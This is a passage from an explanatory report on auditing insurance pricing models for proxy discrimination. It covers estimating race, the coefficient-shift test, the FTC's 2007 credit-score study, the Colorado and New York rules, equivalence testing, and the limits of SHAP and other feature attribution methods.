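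The assumption suits insurance fairly well, since insurers have little reason to price by surname. It fails if a surname also indicates a subgroup whose prices differ, as it might among Asian customers.

### Getting better data on the trait

*Asking customers* gives the most accurate answer for each person who replies. Until December 2023, Pennsylvania prohibited life, accident and health insurers from asking about race on applications. Insurers may now ask, but answering must be voluntary, and they can't use the answers to set prices or decide whom to cover. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Collection of Race and Ethnicity Data in Insurance Applications* (2024) reports that three of ten health insurers in the individual and small-group market asked in 2023, and eight of nine planned to for 2025. Asking reduces privacy because the insurer then holds information it must not use for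 pricing or coverage, and customers have to trust its promise. The data may also be less accurate for customers as a whole, since some people won't answer and they may differ from those who do.

*Matching customers to public records* doesn't require their cooperation, but that makes it intrusive, because people who gave their race to an election office didn't agree to have it attached to their insurance policy. It also works in few places. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes that the vast majority of states, including California, don't record race at voter registration. Even in states that do, the auditor misses everyone who isn't registered and may match some customers to the wrong person. Federal agencies can get better records. A 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring used self-reported data from Social Security files, according to *Assessing Disparate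 Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021).

*A trusted third party* can hold the answers instead, scrambled as in the design by Zhang and colleagues, and the insurer sends it the inputs and claims. Suppose the scrambling flips 20% of answers at random, and the two groups are equally large. A true gap of 100 then appears as 60, which the third party can correct by dividing by 0.6. This correction is safe here, unlike with BISG, because the random flips are unrelated to neighbourhood or price. But it also magnifies the random error, so the third party needs nearly three times as many customers to match the precision of unscrambled answers. More scrambling protects customers better but makes the estimate worse. Someone also has to collect the answers, and customers have to trust whoever does.

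Using a third party seems to be the best of these options for a regulator that can require cooperation. Researchers outside the company usually can't arrange this, so they have to rely on inferred race.

### Reporting a range

When the data don't settle the size of the gap, an auditor can also report every value consistent with them. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus, Mao and Zhou that calculates such ranges. Suppose half the customers in each of the two districts get a discount, and the auditor knows only that group B makes up 80% of South and 20% of North. At one extreme, 70% of group B and 30% of group A get the discount. At the other, the figures are reversed. The gap therefore lies somewhere between −40 and +40 percentage points, whereas weighting would give a single, reassuring estimate of zero.

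This needs no new personal data, so it doesn't reduce privacy any further, but a range that wide can't support a finding in either direction. Including more customers wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing who belongs to which group. An ordinary margin of error leaves out that uncertainty, and it usually also ignores the error in the race probabilities themselves, according to *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024).

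Sharper probabilities narrow the range. If group B made up 98% of South and 2% of North, the same calculation would give −4 to +4 points. Customers' names can help narrow the range, and so can a survey. If a few hundred customers in each district volunteered their group, the auditor could measure the discount rate for A and B separately in each place, provided that the volunteers resemble the other customers.

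## Testing whether permitted inputs stand in for a forbidden one

An auditor who knows the trait, or has estimated it, can look for proxies in two ways. One is to check whether the permitted inputs can predict the trait. If they can, a model could use them as proxies, though it may not. The other, the coefficient-shift test, is to fit a regression without the trait, then add the trait and check whether an input's estimated effect changes. Both tests concern reliance in the wider sense.

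### Predicting the trait from the inputs

Lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, but regulators have never given them a firm rule for doing so, according to research cited by Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test of *proxy capacity*, the extent to which someone could reconstruct the trait from an input. The auditor divides the input's values into regions $R$, such as districts or income bands, and finds the share of people in each region who belong to the group. The input counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold $T$:

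$$\max_R P(\text{group} \mid X \in R) \geq T.$$

The test uses the highest share because an overall measure, such as correlation, can miss a single value that reveals group membership. Suppose half of an insurer's customers belong to group B, and 1% of all customers have an occupation that only members of B hold. The correlation between having that occupation and belonging to B is only about 0.1, but a flexible model can still single out those customers.

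A single threshold for all groups would make proxies for small groups very hard to find. A region can be 95% members of a group that makes up half the population if members are 19 times as likely as other people to be there. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, they would have to be 614 times as likely. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called a Bayes factor, and calculates the threshold from it. For a factor $F$ and a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the population,

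$$T = \frac{F\pi}{1-\pi+F\pi}.$$

With $F = 19$, the threshold is 95% for the group that makes up half the population and 37% for the group that makes up 3%.

In the two-district example, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in South, so the factor is 4. An auditor who required a factor of 19 would clear the district, although its whole effect on the price is a proxy effect. Sharma lets the company choose $F$ and suggests using inputs that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. That is practical, but if an accepted input acts as a proxy, similar inputs will also pass the test.

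Small regions produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor divides 2,000 customers into 100 regions of 20, and every customer has a 50% chance of belonging to group B, regardless of region. There is an 88% chance that at least one region will be at least 75% group B. Sharma recommends confidence intervals that allow for the number of regions. Estimated traits cause missed detections instead, because they pull each region's share of group B towards the average. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate.

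Testing inputs one at a time can miss proxies that work together. Suppose both districts were half A and half B, but group B paid monthly in South and annually in North, while group A did the reverse. Neither the district nor the payment schedule alone would reveal anything about a person's group, but together they would identify it. An auditor can catch this by training a model to predict the trait from all the permitted inputs at once. As Huang and Hooker point out, accurate predictions show only that the inputs could substitute for the trait. They don't show how much a particular pricing model uses them that way.

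### How the coefficient shifts

To measure the size of a proxy effect, the auditor fits two regressions of an outcome $Y$. Here $W$ is the suspect input, $X$ stands for the other permitted inputs and $D$ is the trait:

$$Y = \mu + \phi W + \gamma X + \text{error},$$

$$Y = \mu' + \phi' W + \kappa D + \gamma' X + \text{error}.$$

The difference $\phi - \phi'$ follows a rule that economists call omitted-variable bias:

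$$\phi - \phi' = \kappa \times \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which $D$ rises with $W$ when the other inputs stay the same. So the coefficient shifts only if the input tracks the trait *and* the trait predicts the outcome once the auditor has accounted for the inputs.

In the two-district example with claims as the outcome, $\kappa$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 0.6, so the shift is 60 and the district's coefficient falls from 60 to 0. In the bad-roads version, the same shift lowers it from 110 to 50.

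The test needs accurate data on the trait. Suppose the auditor's labels are wrong for one customer in five, at random. The district's coefficient then falls only from 60 to 44, because the district still helps to predict who really belongs to group B. An auditor who trusted those labels would conclude that about a quarter of the district's effect came from the group, when all of it did.

### The FTC's study of credit scores

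The precedent for this test in insurance is a study that Congress ordered from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency. Car insurers use scores based on credit histories to predict claims, and critics suspected that the scores stood in for race. Five insurers with a combined 27% of the market supplied data from 2000 and 2001, according to insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores* (2007).

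Scores differed widely between groups. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that 26% of African Americans were in the lowest tenth of scores and only 3% were in the highest tenth. Neighbourhood income, age and gender explained little of the difference.

The FTC looked for a proxy effect in three steps. It first checked whether scores predicted claims *within* each racial group, and they did. If the scores had worked only as a proxy for race, they would not have predicted claims within a group, just as the district in the original example doesn't predict which members of group B cost more.

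The FTC then checked whether claims differed between groups after adjusting for risk factors other than the score. For three of the four main types of cover, insurers paid out 25% to 63% more for African American and Hispanic customers than for white customers. For the fourth, which pays for damage to other people's property, only Asian customers had significantly higher claims. Asian customers' scores were about average, so scores couldn't act as a proxy for that difference.

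The last step was the shift test, with claims paid as the outcome. The FTC compared customers in the lowest and highest tenths of scores, before and after adding race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model. For bodily injury cover, the lowest tenth posed 2.20 times the risk of the highest before the additions and 2.10 times after. For collision cover, the ratio fell from 2.03 to 1.93. The largest drop was in comprehensive cover, which includes theft, from 1.95 to 1.74. The FTC warned that it had no good measure of how theft risk varied by area, so race may have been reflecting some of that variation.

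It then estimated how much each input raised the average predicted risk of each group. The second figure in each pair uses the input's effect from the model that included race, ethnicity and income.

| Input | African Americans | Hispanics |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 10% → 8.9% | 4.2% → 3.5% |
| Geographic risk | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.3% → 2.2% |
| Years with the insurer | 0.4% → 0.1% | 2.4% → 1.9% |
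| Prior claims | 2.4% → 2.2% | 0.3% → 0.2% |

In its announcement, the FTC (2007) summarized the first row as proxy effects of 1.1 and 0.7 percent. Those figures are percentage points of predicted risk, and they amount to about 11% of the score's total effect for African Americans and 17% for Hispanics. Most of the score's effect was not a proxy effect, as the FTC said, but the one-sixth share for Hispanics is not negligible. The other rows show that ordinary rating variables can have proxy effects of similar or greater proportions.

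The FTC also built its own scores. When it removed the proxy effect by controlling for race, ethnicity and income while choosing the credit variables, 13 of the 15 variables stayed the same and the score gaps between groups barely changed. When it instead avoided variables that predicted race, the share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 27% to 14%, but the score was much worse at predicting claims.

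The commissioners approved the report four to one. Pamela Jones Harbour dissented, saying she distrusted the integrity of the data, according to insideARM. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) said the industry had "handpicked" the data and the study had still found that scoring was a proxy for race. Both sides could cite the same result in their favor because Congress had not said how large a proxy effect was acceptable.

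### Why the test fails on prices

The FTC used claims as the outcome in its test. Many auditors have only prices, and the test can give a completely different answer when price is the outcome.

A regression of the two-district insurer's price on the district gives price = 120 + 60 × South, with no error at all. If the auditor adds the group, the formula becomes

$$\text{price} = 120 + 60 \times \text{South} + 0 \times \text{B}.$$

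The district's coefficient stays at 60, because two people in the same district pay the same price whatever their group. The test therefore misses the proxy effect, which accounts for the whole difference of 60. This will happen with any model that doesn't receive the trait, as long as the auditor's regression contains the model's inputs and combines them the same way. The inputs then explain the price perfectly, so adding the trait can't improve the fit.

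If the auditor's regression lacks one of the model's inputs, a coefficient can still shift even when the model uses no proxies. Suppose bad roads add 50 to the cost of insuring each customer in South, street parking adds 80 in either district, and the two groups are otherwise equally risky. In both districts, 75% of group B and 25% of group A park on the street. The insurer charges every customer exactly what their road and parking risks cost, so it uses no proxies. An auditor who doesn't know where people park will see South's coefficient fall from 74 to 50 when group is added to the regression, and may wrongly conclude that district is a proxy for group.

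| Case | Outcome | South's coefficient, before → after adding group | Is the district a proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two districts | Claims | 60 → 0 | Yes |
| Original two districts | Price | 60 → 60 | Yes |
| Street parking, missing from the regression | Claims or price | 74 → 50 | No |
| Street parking, included in the regression | Claims or price | 50 → 50 | No |

A regulator who wants to find proxies therefore needs both claims data and all the model's inputs. Premiums can still be used to measure whether groups pay different prices after adjusting for accepted risk factors. Data on life insurance claims may take decades to arrive, which might explain why a regulator would settle for premiums, even though they don't provide a reliable test for proxies.

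### Colorado's draft test

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 21-169 in 2021. The resulting statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021), requires the insurance commissioner to adopt rules on how insurers can show they have tested for unfair discrimination. It covers external data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, and the models that use it. The statute describes unfair discrimination as the use of data that correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, beyond what underlying factors such as losses would reasonably support.

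The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released in late September 2023, would have turned this into a procedure for life insurers:

1. *Estimate race.* The insurer applies BIFSG, the method based on names and addresses, to everyone who has applied since it began using external data.
2. *Test approvals.* It runs a regression of approval on estimated race, and may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants with a p-value below 0.05, and by at least five percentage points, the insurer goes on to the variable test.
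3. *Test premiums.* It does the same for the premium per $1,000 of cover, with a threshold of 5% of the average premium.
4. *Test the variables.* It fits one regression with all its variables and another that adds estimated race, then compares the coefficients of the external variables. If "any difference" appears, the draft deems that variable, and the model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory.
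5. *Fix the problem.* The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to remedy the discrimination, and must report the results to the regulator.

The two-district insurer would reach the variable test because group B pays 36 more than group A, which is 24% of the average price. The outcome is the premium and the regression contains every input, so the coefficient wouldn't change and the insurer would pass.

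An insurer with no proxies would probably fail the test. Real pricing formulas are rarely as simple as the regression an auditor fits to them, and estimated race correlates at least slightly with most things, so nearly every coefficient will change a little when race is added. The draft sets no minimum size for the change and doesn't require statistical significance at this step. A variable also fails if its coefficient grows. The FTC found one such case for property damage, where the lowest tenth of scores looked riskier after the extra variables were added.

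The draft also allows only external variables to fail its test. An insurer's traditional underwriting factors enter the same regressions, but a shift in their coefficients has no consequence. The FTC's figures for prior claims and years with the insurer suggest that this exemption could matter.

Finally, the variable test leaves out the last part of the statute's definition. Group B pays 36 more than group A but costs the insurer 100 more, so the two-district insurer could argue that the outcome doesn't exceed what losses support. The draft has no step at which an insurer could make that argument.

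### What became of the draft

The life insurers' trade association, ACLI, presented its own version of the test in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The state's governance rules, set out in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, require insurers to keep an inventory of their models and external data and to have their boards oversee them. Since October 2025 the rules have covered car and health insurers as well as life insurers. The regulation deals with discrimination by race, although the statute covers other traits too.

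Regulation 10-1-1 also requires insurers to describe the quantitative tests they ran "pursuant to requirements established by the Division". The Division has not established any, so it has kept waiving this duty. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing the tests in that December's reports but said the Division would expect descriptions in later ones. The Division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, five years after the legislature acted. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the waiver now covers all three kinds of insurance and lasts until the Division adopts a testing rule. No news of such a rule had appeared by early December 2026.

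### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services published a draft letter to insurers in January 2024 (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*). It adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11. The letter sets out what the department expects of insurers that use external data or AI in underwriting and pricing (Tam and Potesky, 2024, *NYDFS Adopts Insurance Circular Letter 7 on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

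In New York, insurers must evaluate whether external data serves as a proxy for a protected class. If they find that the data correlates with one, they must determine whether a legitimate business necessity requires its use, according to Mayer Brown (2024). So a New York insurer can defend an input that Colorado's draft would have rejected outright. The two-district insurer would report a correlation of 0.6 between district and group and reply that it needs the district to match prices to costs. The regulator decides whether that counts as a necessity, and a correlation alone won't show that the district predicts costs only because of who lives there.

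The January draft also listed several measures of disparity, including the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. Huang and Hooker point out that the draft didn't settle whether insurers should adjust for risk before calculating these measures. In the two districts, adjusting for risk changes which group appears disadvantaged. Huang and Hooker interpret New York's requirement to look for proxies as compatible with a shift test, but insurers can choose other methods.

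### Standard errors for prices that contain no chance

Colorado's draft would have used ordinary p-values in its first two tests. Huang and Hooker argue that these are wrong for prices. They are calculated from standard errors that treat the gap between a regression's prediction and the actual outcome as random noise. That is reasonable for claims, since two identical drivers can have different luck. But a pricing model normally gives identical drivers the same quote. The gap between the regression and the quote exists because the auditor's formula is simpler than the insurer's, and it may be much larger in some neighbourhoods than in others.

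A "sandwich" estimator allows the size of the gaps to vary with the inputs. Huang and Hooker applied one to public quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. For the coefficient on minority zip codes, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. The ordinary errors were too large for some companies and too small for others, so auditors can't fix the problem by widening every interval a little.

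The shift test raises another problem. Huang and Hooker say that standard practice treats the coefficients from the two regressions as independent and adds their variances. The correct formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi-\hat\phi') = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi')-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi,\hat\phi').$$

The last term matters because both regressions use the same quotes. A new sample would move both coefficients in the same direction, so their difference varies much less than either one alone.

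The suspect input in the Illinois audit was the state's figure for average losses in each zip code. For one insurer, the coefficient on this figure fell by 12.5% when the auditors added an indicator for zip codes with mostly minority residents. The usual formula gave the shift a standard error of 0.0245, too large for the shift to be statistically significant. The corrected formula gave 0.0021, which put the shift almost 16 standard errors from zero. Across the 34 insurers, the correction reduced the standard error by 92% on average. All 34 shifts were significant under the corrected formula, and none were under the usual one. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose shifts were both significant and larger than 10%.

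The correction is right, but it is also needed beyond deterministic prices, because two regressions fitted to the same noisy claims produce correlated estimates too. The FTC had already dealt with this in 2007 by resampling its data 500 times and recalculating the difference between the two models each time, which automatically accounts for the correlation.

With the corrected formula, every insurer's shift is significant, so the verdicts depend only on the 10% threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as their own judgment. Under the same threshold, the FTC's scores would count as a proxy in comprehensive cover, where the effect of the lowest scores fell by 17% on a GLM's log scale, but not in bodily injury (6%) or collision (7%) cover.

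### What the Illinois flags mean

The outcome in Illinois was the quoted premium, so the flags have the weakness described above. The insurers set prices with their own territories and loss data, which the auditors didn't have. The regression contained only the state's loss figure, an indicator for Chicago and the minority indicator. A shift could mean that an insurer's prices track either race or some legitimate cost that the state's figure misses.

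The shift also adds little information beyond the price gap that Huang and Hooker had already measured between minority and white zip codes of comparable risk. By the omitted-variable rule, each shift equals that gap multiplied by $\delta$, which is about 0.09 for every insurer because they all quoted for the same zip codes. The percentage used to decide whether an insurer is flagged then depends on how strongly its prices follow the state's loss figure. One insurer was flagged with a gap of only $35 a year because its prices barely followed the figure, while another with a gap of $120 was not flagged.

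Zip-code averages also limit what an auditor can infer. Suppose an auditor of the two districts has only the average cost in each place and group B's share of residents. The formulas cost = 120 + 60 × South and cost = 100 + 100 × (share in group B) both fit perfectly, so the averages give no reason to prefer either. Illinois has far more than two zip codes, which helps, but if minority neighbourhoods also have worse traffic, a regression that lacks a good measure of traffic will still attribute some of traffic's effect on cost to race.

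Huang and Hooker acknowledge other gaps in the Illinois data. Every quote is for the same customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry, so the audit cannot show how insurers treat drivers with poor credit. The loss figures are averages across all insurers for 2012–2014, while the premiums are from 2017. The Insurance Information Institute had objected to an earlier analysis of the same data because a statewide loss figure is an imperfect stand-in for each insurer's own view of risk. That objection is fair, and only the insurers or their regulator could supply the data to settle it.

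### Pass, fail and insufficient information

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap between groups, and the insurer passes unless the data show otherwise. Under the first steps of Colorado's draft, a small insurer with a 10% gap could pass because it had too few customers for the gap to be significant. A very large insurer would have a significant result even if the gap were a few cents.

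Huang and Hooker recommend *equivalence testing*, which drug regulators use to check that two medicines work in nearly the same way. The test starts by assuming that the gap is too large, so the insurer has to show that it isn't. The regulator first sets a tolerance. Colorado's 5%, for example, comes to about $18.50 on the average Illinois premium of $370. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and compares it with the tolerance. The intervals in the first two rows are invented, and the third is for the Illinois insurer with the smallest gap.

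| 90% interval for the gap | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $4 to $16 | Pass | The whole interval is within the tolerance |
| −$5 to $25 | Insufficient information | The interval crosses the limit |
| $28 to $39 | Fail | The whole interval is beyond the tolerance |

The main advantage of the method is its middle verdict, under which the auditor must collect more data when the interval is −$5 to $25. Under ordinary testing, the same interval would count as no significant difference, and the insurer could advertise a clean result.

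The result still depends heavily on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required insurers to meet both the dollar limit and a ratio of 0.80, which is borrowed from employment law and allows one group to pay up to 25% more than another. All 34 insurers failed the dollar limit, but 17 would have passed on the ratio alone. If a regulator let companies choose between the two tolerances after seeing the results, those 17 would pass.

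The tolerance also affects how many quotes an audit needs. Let a pilot of $n_0$ quotes give a standard error of $s$. For an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict, the full audit needs about

$$n = n_0 \times \frac{6.2\, s^2}{(\text{distance from the true gap to the tolerance})^2}.$$

Suppose a pilot of 200 quotes gives a standard error of $10, and the tolerance is $18.50. If the true gap is $8, the auditor needs about 1,100 quotes to pass the insurer. If the true gap is $16, it is still within the tolerance, but the auditor needs almost 20,000 quotes. An outsider limited to a few hundred quotes a day will often have to report insufficient information when the gap is this close to the tolerance, whereas a regulator with access to the pricing model can run more cases.

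## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A regulator who can run the pricing model at will can also try to work out how much each input contributed to one customer's price. An attribution divides a single prediction among the model's inputs, whereas a surrogate model, like the ones The Markup fitted to Allstate's prices, describes many outputs at once. Attributions are useful to lenders because US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down (Lin and Wang, 2025, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*). *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that research on credit scoring has concentrated on SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model to cases close to the one in question.

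When a report gives race a contribution of zero, mathematical choices that users rarely see partly determine whether that proves the model doesn't rely on race, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to share the winnings of a game among its players. To apply it to a price, put the model's inputs in some order and reveal them one at a time. Before the first one, the best guess at the customer's price is the average over all customers. Each new fact moves the guess, and the last one brings it to the actual price. An input's Shapley value is the average movement it causes over all possible orders:

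$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the expected price when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. The values always add up to the customer's price minus the average price.

A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets $S$, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these sets. KernelSHAP is the most popular program for this. TreeSHAP quickly calculates exact values for models built from decision trees.

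### The choice that decides the result

The formula requires a price for a customer whose inputs are only partly known, but a pricing model can't run with missing values. The program has to fill them in, and there are two common ways to do it.

In the two-district example, a customer who lives in South and belongs to group B pays 180, which is 30 above the average of 150. The model receives only the district, but the auditor also lists the group to see how much of the 30 is attributed to the group.

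Suppose the program is given only the customer's group, B. If it fills in the district *independently*, it draws one from the whole customer base, so North and South are equally likely and the expected price is 150. If it fills in the district *according to the observed correlation*, it draws one from members of group B, 80% of whom live in South, so the expected price is 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 120 = 168.

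| What the program knows | Expected price, filled in independently | Expected price, filled in by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 150 |
| South | 180 | 180 |
| Group B | 150 | 168 |
| South and group B | 180 | 180 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, district first or group first. Averaging over them with independent filling gives

$$\text{district: } \tfrac12\big[(180-150)+(180-150)\big]=30, \qquad \text{group: } \tfrac12\big[(150-150)+(180-180)\big]=0.$$

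With correlated filling, it gives

$$\text{district: } \tfrac12\big[(180-150)+(180-168)\big]=21, \qquad \text{group: } \tfrac12\big[(168-150)+(180-180)\big]=9.$$

So the group gets almost a third of the difference, even though the model never uses it. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Researchers call the first interventional or marginal, and the second observational or conditional.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with the inputs the model used.

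### Which version suits which claim

The interventional version suits a claim about which inputs a model uses, because it always gives zero to an input the model ignores. An auditor should therefore see the group's 0 if the no-effect claim is true. In a test on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and reset them to average values one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to inputs that had little effect on the model.

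The conditional version suits claims about the information an input carries, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes from the input's place in the model's formula. Supporters of the conditional version object that independent filling creates impossible cases, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, warns that ignoring strong dependence between inputs can lead to misleading conclusions. The objection is fair if the question is about real customers, but an auditor checking which inputs the model uses may also want to know what the model does with unusual cases.

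However, the conditional value of 9 doesn't measure proxy discrimination. Suppose that South costs the insurer more only because of its roads, and that groups A and B are equally risky. The insurer would still charge 180 and 120, so the attributions would still be 21 and 9, but the district would no longer be a proxy. The calculation doesn't use claims data, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In the version where South is safer and everyone pays 120, both kinds of Shapley value are zero for every input, although the price contains a proxy effect.

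The size of the 9 is also hard to interpret. Every member of group B gets +9 for group and every member of group A gets −9. This gap of 18 is only half the real price gap of 36 between the groups, because the method attributes the other half to district. If the auditor adds a postcode column that duplicates the district, the customer's attributions become 12 for district, 12 for postcode and 6 for group, although the prices are the same. An auditor can use conditional values to show that prices carry information about a trait, but shouldn't quote them as the amount the trait adds to the price.

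### Permutation importance and integrated gradients

Permutation importance measures how much worse predictions get across the whole model without the correct values of one input. The auditor shuffles that input's values among the customers, runs the model again and compares the errors. In the two-district example, leaving aside luck in individual claims, shuffling the district raises the typical error from 40 to about 58, while shuffling the group changes nothing. An auditor without claims data can instead record how far the prices move.

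Shuffling, like independent filling, can create impossible customers, for which the model has to extrapolate. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) also distinguishes this measure of a fitted model's reliance on an input from measures of how useful the input is for predicting the outcome. For example, the insurer's model could ignore an input that is an excellent predictor of claims.

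Integrated gradients answers a different question: as a reference case turns gradually into this one, which inputs account for the change in the output? A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference case $x'$ to the actual case $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

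Suppose an insurer charges 10 for every thousand miles a customer drives, up to a limit of 6,000 miles. For a customer who drives 10,000 miles and a reference case of zero, the gradient is 10 per thousand miles over the first 60% of the line from zero to 10,000, and zero after that. Mileage is credited with 10 × 0.6 × 10 = 60. If the reference case were 8,000 miles, mileage would be credited with nothing. The method works for neural networks but not for decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

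The 60 correctly measures how much the price differs from that of someone who doesn't drive. But this customer would pay the same after driving a thousand miles more or a thousand fewer, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the 60 that a small change in mileage affects the price.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of mistake is very hard to avoid. Their main theorem has four assumptions:

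1. *Completeness.* The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a reference population.
2. *Linearity.* If the model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own contribution were the whole model.
3. *A spread-out reference population.* Some of the population lies outside the range of values the auditor is asking about.
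4. *A rich class of models.* The model could combine any behaviour near the case in question with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near a case satisfies

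$$\text{sensitivity} \leq 1 - \text{specificity}.$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a real effect, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting no effect. Each is calculated for the least favourable model. A coin toss does equally well on these two measures.

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but behave differently. Suppose two insurers each set prices with a model whose only input is mileage. The first charges everyone 150. The second charges 150 at 10,000 miles, its customers' average, and adds 10 for each thousand miles above that or subtracts 10 for each thousand below. A customer who drives 10,000 miles pays the average price at both, so mileage gets an attribution of zero at both. Driving another thousand miles would add nothing to that customer's price at the first insurer and 10 at the second.

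The theorem therefore shows that a customer's attributions alone can't establish whether raising an input would raise the price, or whether a small change would affect it at all. Some attributions can still be right. For a linear model, common methods recover the behaviour exactly, and an auditor who knows enough about the model's structure may be able to rule out the bad cases. The theorem also doesn't cover the conditional version when inputs are correlated, because giving 9 to an unused input violates the theorem's linearity condition. That exception doesn't make the conditional version better for an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

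Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case theorem might not matter in practice. They used eight public datasets, including one on credit approvals, and trained ten neural networks on each. For 20 cases per dataset, they compared the attributions with what happened when they moved an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the gradient at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

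Model complexity matters for trees as well. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some predictions that the model's output for that case leaves open. The paper proves that interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. An insurer can therefore help an auditor by disclosing the maximum depth of its trees.

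Averaging over many customers doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give an example in which an input affects the output but gets a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the values, and prove that a small average absolute SHAP value then means the input can be dropped with little change to the model's predictions.

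### What direct tests achieve

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead that the auditor define the question precisely and then run the model. To find out whether an input matters near a given case, the auditor can run paired tests with many random values of that input, without a website's limits.

Such a test never reports an effect that isn't there, if the model is deterministic. Its chance of finding a real one after $n$ runs is

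$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change in the input, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect that counts, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If the auditor wants to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in input, and $L$ is 1, five runs give a 92% chance. Testing ten inputs jointly is much more expensive. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. That would have taken the team that audited Italian car insurance about four weeks of quotes, but it is a modest job for a regulator with a copy of the model.

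The formula doesn't apply to trees, because their output can jump. But an auditor who has the trees can read off every value at which they split on an input. The output can't change between two neighbouring splits, so one run in each interval is enough to find every output that changing the input can produce for that customer.

A direct test of this kind establishes what happens to the customers tested. It doesn't show how much each input contributed to the price, which is reasonable to want to know when a customer asks why a premium is so high. Like any paired test, it also misses proxies.

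### How far the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the 2022 paper that named the problem, reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that the same research compared six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

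*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found much the same when it compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model, using 100 test cases. The two methods' lists of the ten most important inputs overlapped by 80%, but the order differed considerably. Whether the applicant owned a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. A lender that had to name the main reason for a decision could therefore give a different one depending on which method it used.

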